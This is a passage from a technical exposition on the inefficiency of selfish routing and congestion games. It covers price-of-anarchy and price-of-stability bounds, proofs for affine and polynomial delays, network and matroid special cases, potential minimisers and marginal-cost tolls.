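| 1 | 0 | 3 | 29 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 26 |

The minimum is 24, so the price of anarchy is 32/24 = 4/3 and the price of stability is 26/24 = 13/12.

### Infinitely many players

The theory is simplest when the traffic consists of infinitely many players, each too small to affect any delay. The load x on a resource can be any nonnegative real number, and the resource's delay d(x) is a continuous, nondecreasing function. In an equilibrium, every player uses a strategy with the smallest delay. Cheng and Jiang (2026) point out in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* that all equilibria of such a game have the same total delay. The two ratios are therefore equal.

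The standard example, due to the economist Pigou, has one unit of traffic and two parallel roads, one with delay x when it carries x units of traffic and the other with a constant delay of 1. If everyone takes the first road, its delay is 1 and nobody gains by switching, so the total delay at equilibrium is 1. The optimum sends half of the traffic along each road, for a total of 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimum is 4/3. A version with two players has the same ratio. Its first road has delay i when i players use it, and its second has a constant delay of 2. Both players may take the first road at equilibrium, for a total of 4, while splitting up gives 1 + 2 = 3.

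No game with affine delays and infinitely many players has a larger ratio. This follows from a bound for general delay functions. Let β be the least upper bound of

y·(d(x) − d(y)) / (x·d(x))

over all allowed delay functions d and all loads x ≥ y ≥ 0 for which the denominator is positive.

**Claim.** If β < 1, the price of anarchy with infinitely many players is at most 1/(1 − β).

**Proof.** Let xᵣ be the loads at equilibrium and yᵣ the optimal loads. Freeze every delay at its equilibrium value dᵣ(xᵣ). At these values, every player already uses a strategy with the smallest delay, so moving everyone to the optimal strategies can't lower the sum:

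sum of xᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ) ≤ sum of yᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ).

Each term on the right equals yᵣ·dᵣ(yᵣ) + yᵣ·(dᵣ(xᵣ) − dᵣ(yᵣ)). The first parts add up to the minimum total delay. The second part is at most β·xᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ) if xᵣ ≥ yᵣ, and at most zero otherwise. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the minimum plus β times the equilibrium total, and rearranging gives the bound. ∎

For an affine delay ax + b with nonnegative a and b, the fraction in the definition of β is at most y(x − y)/x². This is largest at y = x/2, where it equals 1/4, so the bound is 4/3.

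Pigou's two-road example reaches the bound for every class of delay functions that includes the constants. In this example, x units of traffic can take a road with delay d or one with constant delay d(x). At equilibrium, everyone may take the first road, for a total delay of x·d(x). Leaving y units there saves y·(d(x) − d(y)), which is the numerator in the definition of β. The worst ratio with infinitely many players therefore depends on the delay functions, not on the network's shape. Hao and Michini (2020), in *The Price of Anarchy in Series-Parallel Network Congestion Games*, attribute this result to Roughgarden and the use of β to later work by Correa and others.

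*Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) reports that, in empirical studies of real traffic, the ratio oscillates as demand grows, stays far below the worst-case bounds and returns to one in heavy congestion. Pigou's roads behave similarly if we vary the amount of traffic μ. Up to μ = 1/2, everyone takes the road with delay x in both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the ratio is 1. It then rises to 4/3 at μ = 1. For μ > 1, some equilibrium traffic uses the constant road and the ratio is μ/(μ − 1/4), which falls to 8/7 at μ = 2 and about 1.03 at μ = 10.

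The optimum starts using the constant road at half the demand at which the equilibrium does. Wang and colleagues prove this factor of two for all networks with affine delays. The factor follows from the second game. With infinitely many players, the marginal total delay of ax + b is 2ax + b, which is the original delay at twice the load. Doubling an optimal flow therefore gives an equilibrium for twice the demand.

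### The bound 5/2 for finitely many players

With finitely many players, we can no longer treat the delays as fixed, because a player who joins a resource with load z faces delay d(z + 1). This raises the worst ratio for affine delays from 4/3 to 5/2, as proved independently by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (*The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, 2005) and by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein. The proof relies on an inequality for whole numbers.

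**Lemma.** For all nonnegative integers y and z, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

**Proof.** Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side, we have to show that 5y² − 3yz + z² − 3y is at least 0. For y = 0 it equals z². For y = 1 it equals (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative for an integer z. For y ≥ 2, the expression is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals (11/4)y² − 3y, and this is positive. ∎

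**Theorem.** If every delay has the form a·i + b with nonnegative a and b, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2.

**Proof.** Let zᵣ be the loads in an equilibrium and yᵣ the loads in an optimal state. A player who switches alone to their optimal strategy has a delay of at most dᵣ(zᵣ + 1) on each of its resources. At equilibrium the switch can't help, so the player's current delay is at most the sum of these values. Adding up over all players counts each resource yᵣ times:

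equilibrium total ≤ sum of yᵣ·dᵣ(zᵣ + 1) = sum of [aᵣ·yᵣ(zᵣ + 1) + bᵣ·yᵣ].

By the lemma, the first part of each term is at most aᵣ·((5/3)yᵣ² + (1/3)zᵣ²). Since bᵣ is nonnegative, bᵣ·yᵣ is at most (5/3)bᵣ·yᵣ. The right side is therefore at most 5/3 of the minimum plus 1/3 of the equilibrium total. So 2/3 of the equilibrium total is at most 5/3 of the minimum, and the ratio is at most 5/2. ∎

The lemma holds with equality for y = 1 and z = 1 or 2, and the worst game uses exactly these loads. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias construct it with three players and six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃ and g₁, g₂, g₃, each with delay i. Every player has two strategies.

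| | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| Player 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
| Player 3 | h₃, g₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

If all players choose their short strategies, every resource has one user and the total delay is 6, the minimum. If all choose their long strategies, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player has a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches to the short strategy becomes the third user of an h and the second user of a g, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. No player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Its total delay is 15, which is 5/2 times the minimum.

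The theorem's proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, in a sum over the players, so it still works if we average over random states. The 5/2 bound therefore also holds for the coarse correlated equilibria that a navigation app can create by randomizing its recommendations. Roughgarden developed the general framework, called smoothness, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

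A tighter bound holds for the best equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (2005) proves that the price of stability for these delays is at most 1.6 and gives games in which it comes close to 1.577.

None of these bounds applies to an individual player's delay. Suppose a journey has k stages, each with one short arc and k − 1 detours of k arcs each, and every arc's delay equals the number of players using it. One traveller crosses all the stages, and each stage also has k − 1 local players who cross only that stage. If the traveller takes the short arcs and the local players in each stage all take different detours, everyone has a delay of k. If everyone takes the short arcs, each short arc has delay k. Switching to an empty detour would also give a delay of k, so this is an equilibrium. The local players still have a delay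 of k, but the traveller's is now k². The game has N = k² − k + 1 players, so the delay of the worst-off player can grow by a factor of about √N. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that this is the worst possible order of growth. In symmetric games the corresponding factor is at most 5/2.

### Polynomial delays

For the delay iᵖ, the same proof needs an inequality of the form

y(z + 1)ᵖ ≤ λ·yᵖ⁺¹ + μ·zᵖ⁺¹,

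which gives the bound λ/(1 − μ). For p = 2 the best constants are λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, with equality at y = 1 and z = 2 or 3, and the bound is 115/12. Aland and co-authors found the exact price of anarchy for every p. The table gives it for polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients.

| Degree p | Infinitely many players | Finitely many players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
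| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 |

According to Hao and Michini (2023), in *Price of Anarchy in Paving Matroid Congestion Games*, the ratio grows like p/ln p with infinitely many players and is at most φᵖ⁺¹ with finitely many, where φ is the positive solution of (φ + 1)ᵖ = φᵖ⁺¹ and itself grows like p/ln p. The large values come from resources with few users, where one more player greatly increases the delay. With delay i⁴, a second user multiplies the delay by 16, but a hundred-and-first user raises it by only about 4%.

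### Weak convexity gives no bound

Weakly convex delays help us compute the optimum, but they don't limit how bad the equilibria can be. Give every resource in the three-player game the weakly convex delay i − 1. If all players use their short strategies, the total delay is 0, which is optimal. If they all use their long strategies, each player has a delay of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, for a total of 6. This is a strict equilibrium, because a player who switched to the short strategy would have a delay of 2 + 1 = 3.

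Adding a small positive ε to every delay makes the ratio finite. The minimum becomes 6ε and the equilibrium total becomes 6 + 9ε, so the ratio is 1/ε + 3/2, which we can make as large as we like by shrinking ε.

With infinitely many players, steep delays have the same effect. If the delay x on Pigou's first road is replaced by xᵖ, all the traffic still takes this road at equilibrium, for a total delay of 1. But when p is large, diverting a small part of the traffic to the constant road makes the first road almost free of delay. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the optimal total is about 3.5 for p = 10 and about 18 for p = 100. The optimum of this game is easy to find for every p.

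### Affine delays with negative intercepts

The bound of 5/2 does not apply to the delay i − 1 + ε, which is affine and positive at every load i but has a negative constant term, ε − 1. Piliouras and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is unbounded when such functions are allowed, even with two players, two strategies each and at most four resources.

In the earlier game, where each of two jobs needs a converter on a different machine, let every machine and converter have delay i when i jobs use it. If both jobs use their converters, each has a delay of 2. A job that switched to the machine where it needs no converter would share that machine and still have a delay of 2, so this is an equilibrium. The total delay is 4, while the minimum is 2. This ratio of 2 is the worst possible for two players under the original assumptions.

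Subtracting 1 − ε from the delay of each machine doesn't change the incentives, because every strategy contains exactly one machine and so all of a player's options improve by the same amount. The equilibrium total falls to 2 + 2ε and the minimum to 2ε, so the ratio rises from 2 to 1 + 1/ε. Piliouras and colleagues object that such a ratio depends on constants that don't affect how the players behave. The objection is fair if one wants to predict behaviour, but a planner may still care about the proportion of travel time that coordination would save. The totals differ by 2 in both versions of the game, so a planner who counts the hours lost would consider the two equally bad.

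### How fragile the worst equilibria are

Players may not settle in the worst equilibrium of the three-player game, where they all use their long strategies. A player's long strategy is never better than their short one, and it is equally good only if both other players also use long strategies. If player 1 switches to the short strategy, their own delay doesn't change, but player 2 can then lower theirs from 5 to 3 by switching too. Player 3 can then switch and go from 6 to 2, which brings the players to the optimum.

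The worst equilibrium of this game has the largest potential of any state, 12, compared with 6 at the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the worst equilibria in the standard tight examples are unstable, in the sense that players who gradually shift towards better strategies reach them only from a negligible set of starting points.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure how strongly players prefer their equilibrium strategies. They calculate how much each player's delay would increase if that player alone switched to their strategy in an optimal state. The stability margin S is the sum of these increases divided by the equilibrium's total delay. They prove that S is zero in any game that attains the worst ratio for its number of players and its class of convex delays, so every player in such a game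 is indifferent between the two strategies.

In the three-player game with delay i − 1 + ε, switching would increase each player's delay by 1 − ε. The players are therefore not indifferent when ε < 1, so some other three-player game with the same type of delay must have a larger ratio. Multiplying the delays of g₁, g₂ and g₃ by ε gives such a game. Each player at the equilibrium then has a delay of 2 + 2ε + ε² with either strategy, and at ε = 0.1 the ratio rises from 11.5 to about 20.

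A large margin guarantees a better equilibrium. For affine delays with nonnegative coefficients, the proof of the 5/2 bound gives a simple version of this. By the definition of S, the players' delays after their individual switches add up to 1 + S times the equilibrium total, so

(1 + S)·(equilibrium total) ≤ (5/3)·(minimum) + (1/3)·(equilibrium total),

and the ratio is at most 5/(2 + 3S). A margin of 1/2 limits it to 10/7. Hill and colleagues use a linear programme to obtain sharper bounds for some delay functions, but its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

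Players who choose one after another, each anticipating how the later ones will react, do not always avoid bad outcomes. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, by Correa, de Jong and colleagues, analyzes this for symmetric networks with linear delays. Choosing in sequence lowers the worst ratio from 8/5 to 7/5 for two players, but with N players the ratio can grow at least in proportion to √N, so the outcome can be far worse than any ordinary equilibrium.

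### Symmetric games and networks

In the three-player game, each player has different strategies. If all players share the same strategies, a player at equilibrium must also be content not to take any *other* player's optimal strategy. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias average over all N of these options. Some of the resources a player considers switching to are already in the player's current strategy, and there the switch adds no load. For delay i, this gives

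equilibrium total ≤ ((N − 1)/N)·(sum of yᵣ·zᵣ) + (sum of yᵣ),

and the lemma turns it into a price of anarchy of at most (5N − 2)/(2N + 1). The bound is 8/5 for two players, 13/7 for three and 2 for four, and it approaches 5/2 as N grows. The four-player network, with its ratio of 4/3, is therefore well below the worst case for its size.

It was an open question for more than a decade whether symmetric networks can reach this bound, until Correa and colleagues proved that they can. Their networks consist of N disjoint paths from the origin to the destination, with extra arcs connecting the paths. *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) constructs symmetric networks with polynomial delays that are as bad as the worst networks in which players have different endpoints. Giving all players the same origin and destination makes the optimum easy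 to compute, but it hardly limits how bad the equilibria can be when there are many players.

The connecting arcs are essential. Fotakis proved that on extension-parallel networks, where every equilibrium minimises the potential, the ratio is at most 1/(1 − β), the same bound as for infinitely many players. For affine delays, this bound is 4/3.

In a series-parallel network, any two pieces can be placed in a row, not just a piece and a single arc. Fotakis's network with three pairs of parallel arcs belongs to this larger class. Its equilibrium without the direct arc has a total delay of 15 and its optimum has a total delay of 11, so the ratio is 15/11, slightly more than 4/3. Hao and Michini prove that the worst ratio for series-parallel networks with affine delays is between 27/19 ≈ 1.42 and 2.

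Their upper bound starts from an inequality by Fotakis,

equilibrium total ≤ minimum + β·(equilibrium total) + Δ.

To compute Δ, we move players from the resources that the equilibrium overuses to those that it underuses. If a resource has equilibrium load z, we add d(z) to Δ for each unit of load we remove from it, or subtract d(z + 1) for each unit we add to it. In Fotakis's network, we remove one unit from each of three arcs with delay 2 and add one unit to the direct arc, with delay 5, so Δ = 6 − 5 = 1. If the equilibrium minimises the potential, Δ is at most zero. Hao and Michini show that for every equilibrium on a series-parallel network with affine delays, Δ is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. Since β is also 1/4, the equilibrium total is at most twice the minimum.

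For polynomial delays of degree p, the ratio on series-parallel networks is at most 2ᵖ⁺¹ − 1, according to *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*. The bound is 7 for quadratic delays and 31 for degree four, compared with 9.58 and 268 without the restriction to series-parallel networks.

### Matroid games

A greedy algorithm finds the optimum of a matroid game, and the players themselves reach an equilibrium quickly. But with affine delays, that equilibrium can be as bad as in any other congestion game. When each player chooses one resource from a personal list, the ratio of the equilibrium's total delay to the optimal total delay can approach 5/2 as the number of players grows. *Price of Anarchy for Graphic Matroid Congestion Games* (2024) shows that the worst ratio also approaches 5/2 when all players have the same strategies, the spanning trees of one graph.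 For N = 2, 3 and 4 players, the worst ratio in these games is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1).

The ratio is much smaller if each player may choose any k of the available resources. Hao and Michini cite de Jong and colleagues, who proved that with affine delays the ratio is at most 1.4131 and approaches 1.35188 as the number of players grows.

This is because players can swap any resource for any other. Suppose that at an equilibrium resource u is overused and v is underused, compared with the optimum. Then some player A doesn't use v, and some player B uses u. If any player uses u but not v, the delay on u is at most the delay v would have with one more user, since otherwise that player would swap u for v. If there is no such player, B uses both resources and A uses neither. Because all strategies have the same size, A must use some resource w that B doesn't. B doesn't want to swap u for w, and A doesn't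 want to swap w for v. So the delay on u is at most the delay v would have with one more user, multiplied by the factor by which one extra user would increase the delay on w.

For polynomial delays of degree p, this factor is at most 2ᵖ, and Hao and Michini derive a price of anarchy of at most 2ᵖ/(1 − β). For quadratic delays the bound is about 6.5, compared with 9.58 for general games. For affine delays it is 8/3, which is weaker than the result of de Jong and colleagues, so their result needs a separate argument.

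Hao and Michini extend the method to paving matroids, in which every set with fewer resources than a strategy is independent. Mathematicians conjecture that almost all matroids are paving. When all players share the same paving matroid and delays are affine, the worst ratio lies between 13/9 ≈ 1.44 and 17/7 ≈ 2.43. The upper bound is only slightly below the general worst case of 5/2, but it proves that these games can't reach it.

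The table summarises the results for affine delays with nonnegative coefficients.

| Game | Worst ratio |
|---|---|
| Infinitely many players | 4/3 |
| Extension-parallel network, same origin and destination | 4/3 |
| Any k resources, same for all players | at most 1.4131 |
| Series-parallel network, same origin and destination | between 27/19 and 2 |
| Paving matroid, same for all players | between 13/9 and 17/7 |
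| Any network, same origin and destination | (5N − 2)/(2N + 1) |
| Spanning trees of the same graph | approaches 5/2 |
| One resource from a personal list | approaches 5/2 |
| Any game with three or more players | 5/2 |

### Players who tolerate a small loss

Drivers may not notice or care that another route is 1% faster. Cheng and Jiang study approximate equilibria with infinitely many players, in which every route in use takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one. A navigation app could use this tolerance to reduce the total delay.

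In a network of ten copies of Pigou's two roads in a row, everyone takes the congestible road in every copy at the exact equilibrium, for a total delay of 10. If each driver instead takes the constant road in exactly one copy, with a tenth of the drivers doing so in each copy, the congestible roads have delay 0.9 and every driver's total delay is 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, which avoids all the constant roads, then takes 10 · 0.9 = 9. Every driver's route is therefore about 1% slower than the fastest one, but its delay is 9% lower than at the exact equilibrium.

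If the drivers tolerate routes that take 50% longer than the fastest one, the app can reach the optimum in this network. Each driver takes the constant road in five of the ten copies, with half the traffic on each road. Each driver's route then takes 7.5, while the fastest available route takes 5.

For polynomial delays of degree p and small ε, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total delay of an approximate equilibrium can differ from that of an exact one by a fraction of about √(pε) in either direction. When delays are linear, a tolerance of 1% can therefore change the total by roughly 10%. On series-parallel networks whose routes have at most h arcs, the largest reduction is about hε and the largest increase is ε. On networks like the one in Braess's paradox, however, the change can be of order √ε even though no route has more than three arcs.

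## The equilibrium that minimises the potential

In a symmetric network with weakly convex delays, the flow algorithm returns a socially optimal state if the i-th copy of each arc has cost m(i), and an equilibrium with the smallest potential if it has cost d(i). With affine delays, the worst equilibrium of such a network can have almost 5/2 times the minimum total delay, but an equilibrium with the smallest potential never has that much.

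**Theorem.** Suppose that a game has the integer decomposition property and satisfies the box condition, and that its delays are nonnegative and nondecreasing with β < 1. Then every state that minimises the potential has a total delay of at most 1/(1 − β) times the minimum.

This is the bound for infinitely many players, so it is 4/3 for affine delays with nonnegative coefficients and (27 + 6√3)/23 ≈ 1.63 for quadratic ones. Fotakis proved it for symmetric networks in the journal version of the paper on extension-parallel networks, and notes that Anshelevich and colleagues proved the same bound differently. Kleer and Schäfer extended it to all games that satisfy the two conditions, including networks with a common origin, symmetric totally unimodular games and matroid games. Since a potential minimiser is an equilibrium, the price of stability is also at most this bound.

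### Splitting the difference into moves

Let x be the loads of a potential minimiser and y the loads of a socially optimal state. The proof turns x into y by a list of moves, each of which takes one unit off some resources and adds one unit to others. The list has to satisfy three conditions:

- the moves add up to y − x;
- a move only takes units off resources where x is larger than y, and only adds units where x is smaller;
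- any single move, made on its own from x, leads to the loads of some state.

A move can require several players to switch at once, so the third condition is weaker than asking for a switch by one player.

In a symmetric network, the difference between two flows x and y splits into loops, and these loops are the moves. Each carries one unit, forwards along arcs where y is larger and backwards along arcs where x is larger. Sending a unit around a loop changes x into another flow of N units. This flow splits into N routes and perhaps some cycles, which we can discard without raising the potential.

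For other games, Kleer and Schäfer find the moves geometrically. They restrict the aggregation polytope to the load vectors that lie between x and y on every resource and for which the slack of each constraint (the gap between its two sides) lies between its values at x and at y. The box condition ensures that this smaller polytope has integer vertices and that every edge has a direction whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or −1.

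Since x is a vertex, we can take the first move to be one unit along an edge that starts at x. Subtracting this move from y gives a load vector that is still in the polytope and closer to x. We repeat this with the new vector in place of y until it equals x. By integer decomposition, x plus any single move is the load vector of a state.

### Adding up the moves

**Proof of the theorem.** No move can lower the potential, because x minimises it. Adding a unit to a resource raises the potential by d(x + 1), and removing one lowers it by d(x). So for every move, the sum of d(x) over the resources that lose a unit is at most the sum of d(x + 1) over those that gain one.

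We now add up these inequalities. A resource with x > y loses a unit in exactly x − y moves, and a resource with x < y gains one in exactly y − x moves. This gives

Δ = sum over x > y of (x − y)·d(x) − sum over x < y of (y − x)·d(x + 1) ≤ 0.

It remains to compare the two total delays resource by resource. Where x > y, the definition of β gives y·d(x) ≤ y·d(y) + β·x·d(x), so

x·d(x) = y·d(x) + (x − y)·d(x) ≤ y·d(y) + β·x·d(x) + (x − y)·d(x).

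Where x < y, both d(x) and d(x + 1) are at most d(y), because loads are whole numbers and delays are nondecreasing. Therefore

x·d(x) ≤ y·d(y) − (y − x)·d(x + 1).

Summing over all resources, we find that the minimiser's total delay is at most the minimum, plus β times the minimiser's total delay, plus Δ. Since Δ ≤ 0, rearranging gives the bound. ∎

In the four-player network, let x be the state with everyone on s-u-v-t and y the two-and-two state. Four moves lead from x to y. Two of them replace s→u and u→v by s→v, and the other two replace u→v and v→t by u→t. Each move shifts a unit from an arc with delay 4 and the zero-delay middle arc to another arc with delay 4. This leaves the potential unchanged, so Δ = 0. The other inequalities also hold with equality, and 32 = 24 + (1/4)·32. The total delay of this minimiser is exactly 4/3 times the optimum, which is the theorem's upper bound.

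### Ties between minimisers

The smallest potential in that network is 20, and states with total delays of 26, 29 and 32 all attain it. The theorem applies to all of them but doesn't specify which one the algorithm should choose.

With weakly convex delays there is a way to choose. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, by Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), studies players who care partly about their own delay and partly about the total. If every player gives the total a weight w between 0 and 1, the game has the potential

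(1 − w)·(Rosenthal's potential) + w·(total delay).

The flow algorithm minimises this function if the i-th copy of an arc has cost (1 − w)·d(i) + w·m(i). It computes the equilibrium when w = 0 and the social optimum when w = 1.

A tiny positive w breaks ties in favour of a low total delay. In the four-player network, with three players on s-u-v-t, the fourth unit adds 8 + 6w to the objective on the middle route, 8 + 3w on an outer route, and 8 if it goes backwards along u→v. The algorithm therefore takes the backward route and reaches the state with total delay 26, which it returns for every w between 0 and 1/2. For every w above 1/2, it returns the optimal state, with total delay 24.

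If the delays are whole numbers, any two different potentials differ by at least 1. We can then use the prices d(i) + ε·m(i), with ε smaller than 1 divided by the largest possible total delay. The ε·m(i) terms add up to less than 1, so they only affect the choice between states with the same potential.

### Two parallel links

In the four-player network, the total delay of the best equilibrium is only 13/12 times the minimum, so the network doesn't show that the price of stability can reach 4/3. To show that, we need a game in which every equilibrium is bad.

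The two-player version of Pigou's example becomes such a game if we raise the constant delay from 2 to 2 + ε. A player on the constant link would then always switch, so the only equilibrium has both players on the first link, with a total delay of 4. If the players split up, the total delay is 3 + ε, so the ratio approaches 4/3 as ε shrinks.

For quadratic delays, in the worst case a fraction 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 of the equilibrium load stays on the first link in the optimum. No whole number of players gives this fraction exactly, but 4 out of 7 comes close. If the links have delays i² and 49 + ε, all seven players take the first link at equilibrium, for a total delay of 343. In the optimum, three of them take the second link instead, and the total delay is 64 + 147 + 3ε. The ratio is about 1.6256 for small ε, compared with a bound of about 1.6258.

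Kleer and Schäfer show that the bound is tight for every class of delay functions that contains the nonnegative constants and is closed under rescaling the load. They choose two loads that nearly attain β, scale them up until both are whole numbers of players, and give the second link a delay just above the equilibrium delay of the first. The example is a symmetric game in which each player picks one resource, so restricting attention to such games doesn't lower the bound.

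### An approximation when the optimum is hard to find

The proof does not use weak convexity, so the theorem also applies to symmetric networks whose delays are only nondecreasing. Finding an optimum there is NP-hard, and Meyers and Schulz suggest using the equilibrium from minimum-cost flow instead. The theorem bounds the error of this substitution. Since loads are whole numbers, we need to compute β only over whole-number loads.

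The delay 0, 1, 1, 1, … made the 3-Partition network hard. For this delay, the fraction in the definition of β is largest when y = 1 and x = 2, where it equals 1/2, so the guarantee is a factor of 2. The network also has arcs with zero delay up to a capacity and a delay of M beyond it. If M is large, a minimiser stays within these capacities, so these arcs don't weaken the guarantee.

With the numbers 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, that network has 38 players and twelve arcs with the delay 0, 1, 1, 1, …. Each player uses exactly one of these arcs, and at least one player uses each arc. An arc with load x contributes x − 1 to the potential, so *every* state within the capacities has potential 38 − 12 = 26 and is a minimiser. The total delays of these states range from 32 to 38, the maximum occurring when every player has a delay of 1. In larger networks of this kind, the worst minimiser can have almost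 twice the total delay of the optimum.

Choosing the best of these minimisers is the original NP-hard problem. The tie-breaking prices don't help, because they would be 0, 1 + 2ε, 1 + ε, …, and the algorithm could use the third copy of an arc without the second.

Adding a fixed delay to every arc improves the guarantee. If we add 1 to the delay of each of the twelve arcs, every player's delay rises by 1 and the problem stays just as hard. But the delays are now 1, 2, 2, 2, …, for which β is only 1/4, so every minimiser is within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum. The same factor holds for any nonnegative, nondecreasing delay d for which d(i)/i never increases.

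For arbitrary nondecreasing delays, the guarantee can be as weak as a factor of N. Whenever d(x) is larger than d(y), y is at most x − 1, so the fraction is at most (N − 1)/N. For an example that approaches a factor of N as ε shrinks, suppose one link has delay 0 for up to N − 1 players and delay 1 for N players, and a second link has a constant delay of 1 + ε. At the only equilibrium, all N players use the first link, each with a delay of 1. Moving one player to the second link would reduce the total delay from N to 1 + ε.

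The method also requires finding a state that minimises the potential. With nonnegative, nondecreasing delays, a state has zero potential exactly when its total delay is zero. So when it is NP-hard to decide whether the minimum total delay is zero, as with arc-disjoint paths, minimising the potential is also NP-hard.

### Finding the best equilibrium

Finding the equilibrium with the least total delay, rather than the least potential, is NP-hard in the spanning-tree games of Ackermann and colleagues, whose delays first fall and then rise. The players may also reach a very poor equilibrium on their own. In the triangle with three players, where an edge has delay 1, 0 or 1 for one, two or three users, all players may choose the same tree. Each player then has a delay of 2, and would still have a delay of 2 after replacing either edge with the unused one. This is therefore an equilibrium with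 a total delay of 6, although another equilibrium has the optimal total delay of 0.

Hoefer and Skopalik prove that deciding whether some equilibrium attains the optimal loads is NP-hard even without irregular delays, for three players in a symmetric series-parallel network with linear delays. The problem is hard even though both the optimum and a potential minimiser are easy to compute in this setting.

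Their proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers, whose sum a is even, into two parts with equal sums. Each number z becomes a pair of parallel arcs with delays 2z·i and z·i when i players use them. The pairs connect in series from the origin to the destination, and another arc, with delay (3a/4)·i, goes directly from the origin to the destination.

The lists 2, 2 and 1, 3 both have sum 4, so the direct arc has delay 3i in both networks. The optimum sends one player along the direct arc, with a delay of 3, and the other two along separate arcs in every pair, with a combined delay of 12, for a total of 15. Either of those two would have a delay of 6 after switching to the direct arc, so the state is an equilibrium only if their combined delay of 12 is split into exactly 6 each.

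With the list 2, 2, each player takes the slower arc in one pair and has a delay of 4 + 2 = 6. With the list 1, 3, the players' delays are 5 and 7 or 4 and 8, depending on who takes which arcs. One player always wants to switch, so no equilibrium has a total delay of 15. In general, an optimal equilibrium exists exactly when the list can be split into two equal halves.

The potential minimiser has the same form for both lists. Two players take the direct arc and the third takes the faster arc in each pair, which gives a potential of 13 and a total delay of 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. For the list 2, 2, the best equilibrium has a potential of 15, so it isn't a minimiser, and no tie-breaking rule among minimisers would select it. But the planner loses little by using the minimiser, since its total delay is 16/15 times the optimum in both networks.

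The reduction uses numbers with many digits. Hoefer and Skopalik remark that a similar reduction from 3-Partition gives strong NP-hardness when the number of players can vary.

### General games have a higher price of stability

If the difference between two load vectors doesn't split into feasible moves, a potential minimiser can have a cost more than 1/(1 − β) times the optimum. In an example with four players and affine delays, each player chooses between a common resource with delay 2i and a private resource with constant delay 5 + ε. Each ordered pair of players also has a linking resource with delay i. A player who chooses the common resource also uses the three linking resources for the pairs in which they come first, and a player who chooses their private resource also uses the three for the pairs in which they come second.

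Suppose that k of the other three players choose the common resource. A player then has a delay of

- 2(k + 1) + k + 2(3 − k) = 8 + k with the common resource;
- 5 + ε + 2k + (3 − k) = 8 + k + ε with the private resource.

Everyone therefore prefers the common resource, whatever the others do. At the only equilibrium, each player has a delay of 11, for a total of 44. If they all used their private resources, the total would be 32 + 4ε. The ratio approaches 11/8 as ε goes to 0, which is more than 4/3.

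Each linking resource has one user in each state, so the two load vectors differ only on the common and private resources. Moving one unit of load from the common resource to a private one would lower the potential by 3 − ε. But no state has the resulting loads, because a player who switches also changes the loads on the linking resources.

In general congestion games with affine delays, the price of stability is exactly 1 + √3/3 ≈ 1.577, a result Fotakis credits to Caragiannis and colleagues. Kleer and Schäfer report that for polynomial delays of degree p, the price of stability grows like p + 1 in the general case, which Christodoulou and Gairing studied. Under the two conditions, it grows only like p/ln p.

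An upper bound of p + 1 follows directly from the potential. For the delay iᵖ, the sum 1ᵖ + 2ᵖ + … + xᵖ is at least xᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1). The total delay of any state is thus at most p + 1 times its potential, and this also holds for polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients. Since delays are nondecreasing, the potential is never larger than the total delay. Therefore

minimiser's total delay ≤ (p + 1)·(minimiser's potential) ≤ (p + 1)·(optimal state's potential) ≤ (p + 1)·(minimum total delay).

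This argument works for any strategy sets, but it gives only 2 for affine delays.

The price of stability is far larger when players can have different sizes, like cars and lorries that add different loads to a road. For polynomial delays of degree p ≥ 9, *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) proves a lower bound of (c·φ)ᵖ⁺¹, where φ is the same number as in the price of anarchy for polynomial delays, and c is at least 0.38 and approaches 1/2. For degree nine this bound is about 700, while the price of stability for players of equal size is at most 10. The game in the proof has only one equilibrium, so there is no better one to choose.

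## Tolls that make the optimum an equilibrium

A planner who can't assign players to strategies may still be able to charge them for the resources they use. With suitable charges, the players play the second game, in which m replaces d, and a socially optimal state of the original game is one of its equilibria.

### Charging for the delay to others

The marginal total delay m(i) is a user's own delay d(i) plus the extra delay that user causes the others, (i−1)·(d(i) − d(i−1)). Under the marginal-cost toll, every user pays an amount equal to this extra delay. Delay plus toll is then m(i), and the potential of the tolled game is the original total delay. The toll changes with the load, and a user who is alone on a resource pays nothing.

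In the four-player network, suppose two players use each outer route. A player on s-u-t has these options:

| Route | Delay | Toll | Delay plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-u-t (current) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 | 7 |
| s-u-v-t | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 8 |
| s-v-t | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | 9 |

Without tolls, the player would switch to s-u-v-t to save one unit of delay. With tolls, the player stays.

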